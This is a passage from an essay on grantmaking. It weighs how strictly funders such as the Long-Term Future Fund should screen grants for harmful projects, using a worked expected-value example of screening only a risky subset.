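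A fund that turns away promising projects for lack of money, as the Long-Term Future Fund did in late 2023, therefore loses little by screening strictly. A funder with more money than good proposals loses more each time it wrongly rejects a project. Coefficient Giving may be closer to this second case, since it now has to recruit founders for much of the work it wants done.

A funder can also lose less good by screening fewer grants. Suppose a quick first look puts 20 of the 100 grants, including the harmful one, in a risky group. The other 19 in the group are worth 190 units, so screening only this group loses 0.2 × 190 = 38 units of good. Even if the refused money goes unspent, the screen is then worthwhile for any harm above 76 units, which is less than the value of a single hit. The first look only needs to separate projects that could do serious damage from those that almost certainly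 won't do any, such as the mathematician's search for a proof.
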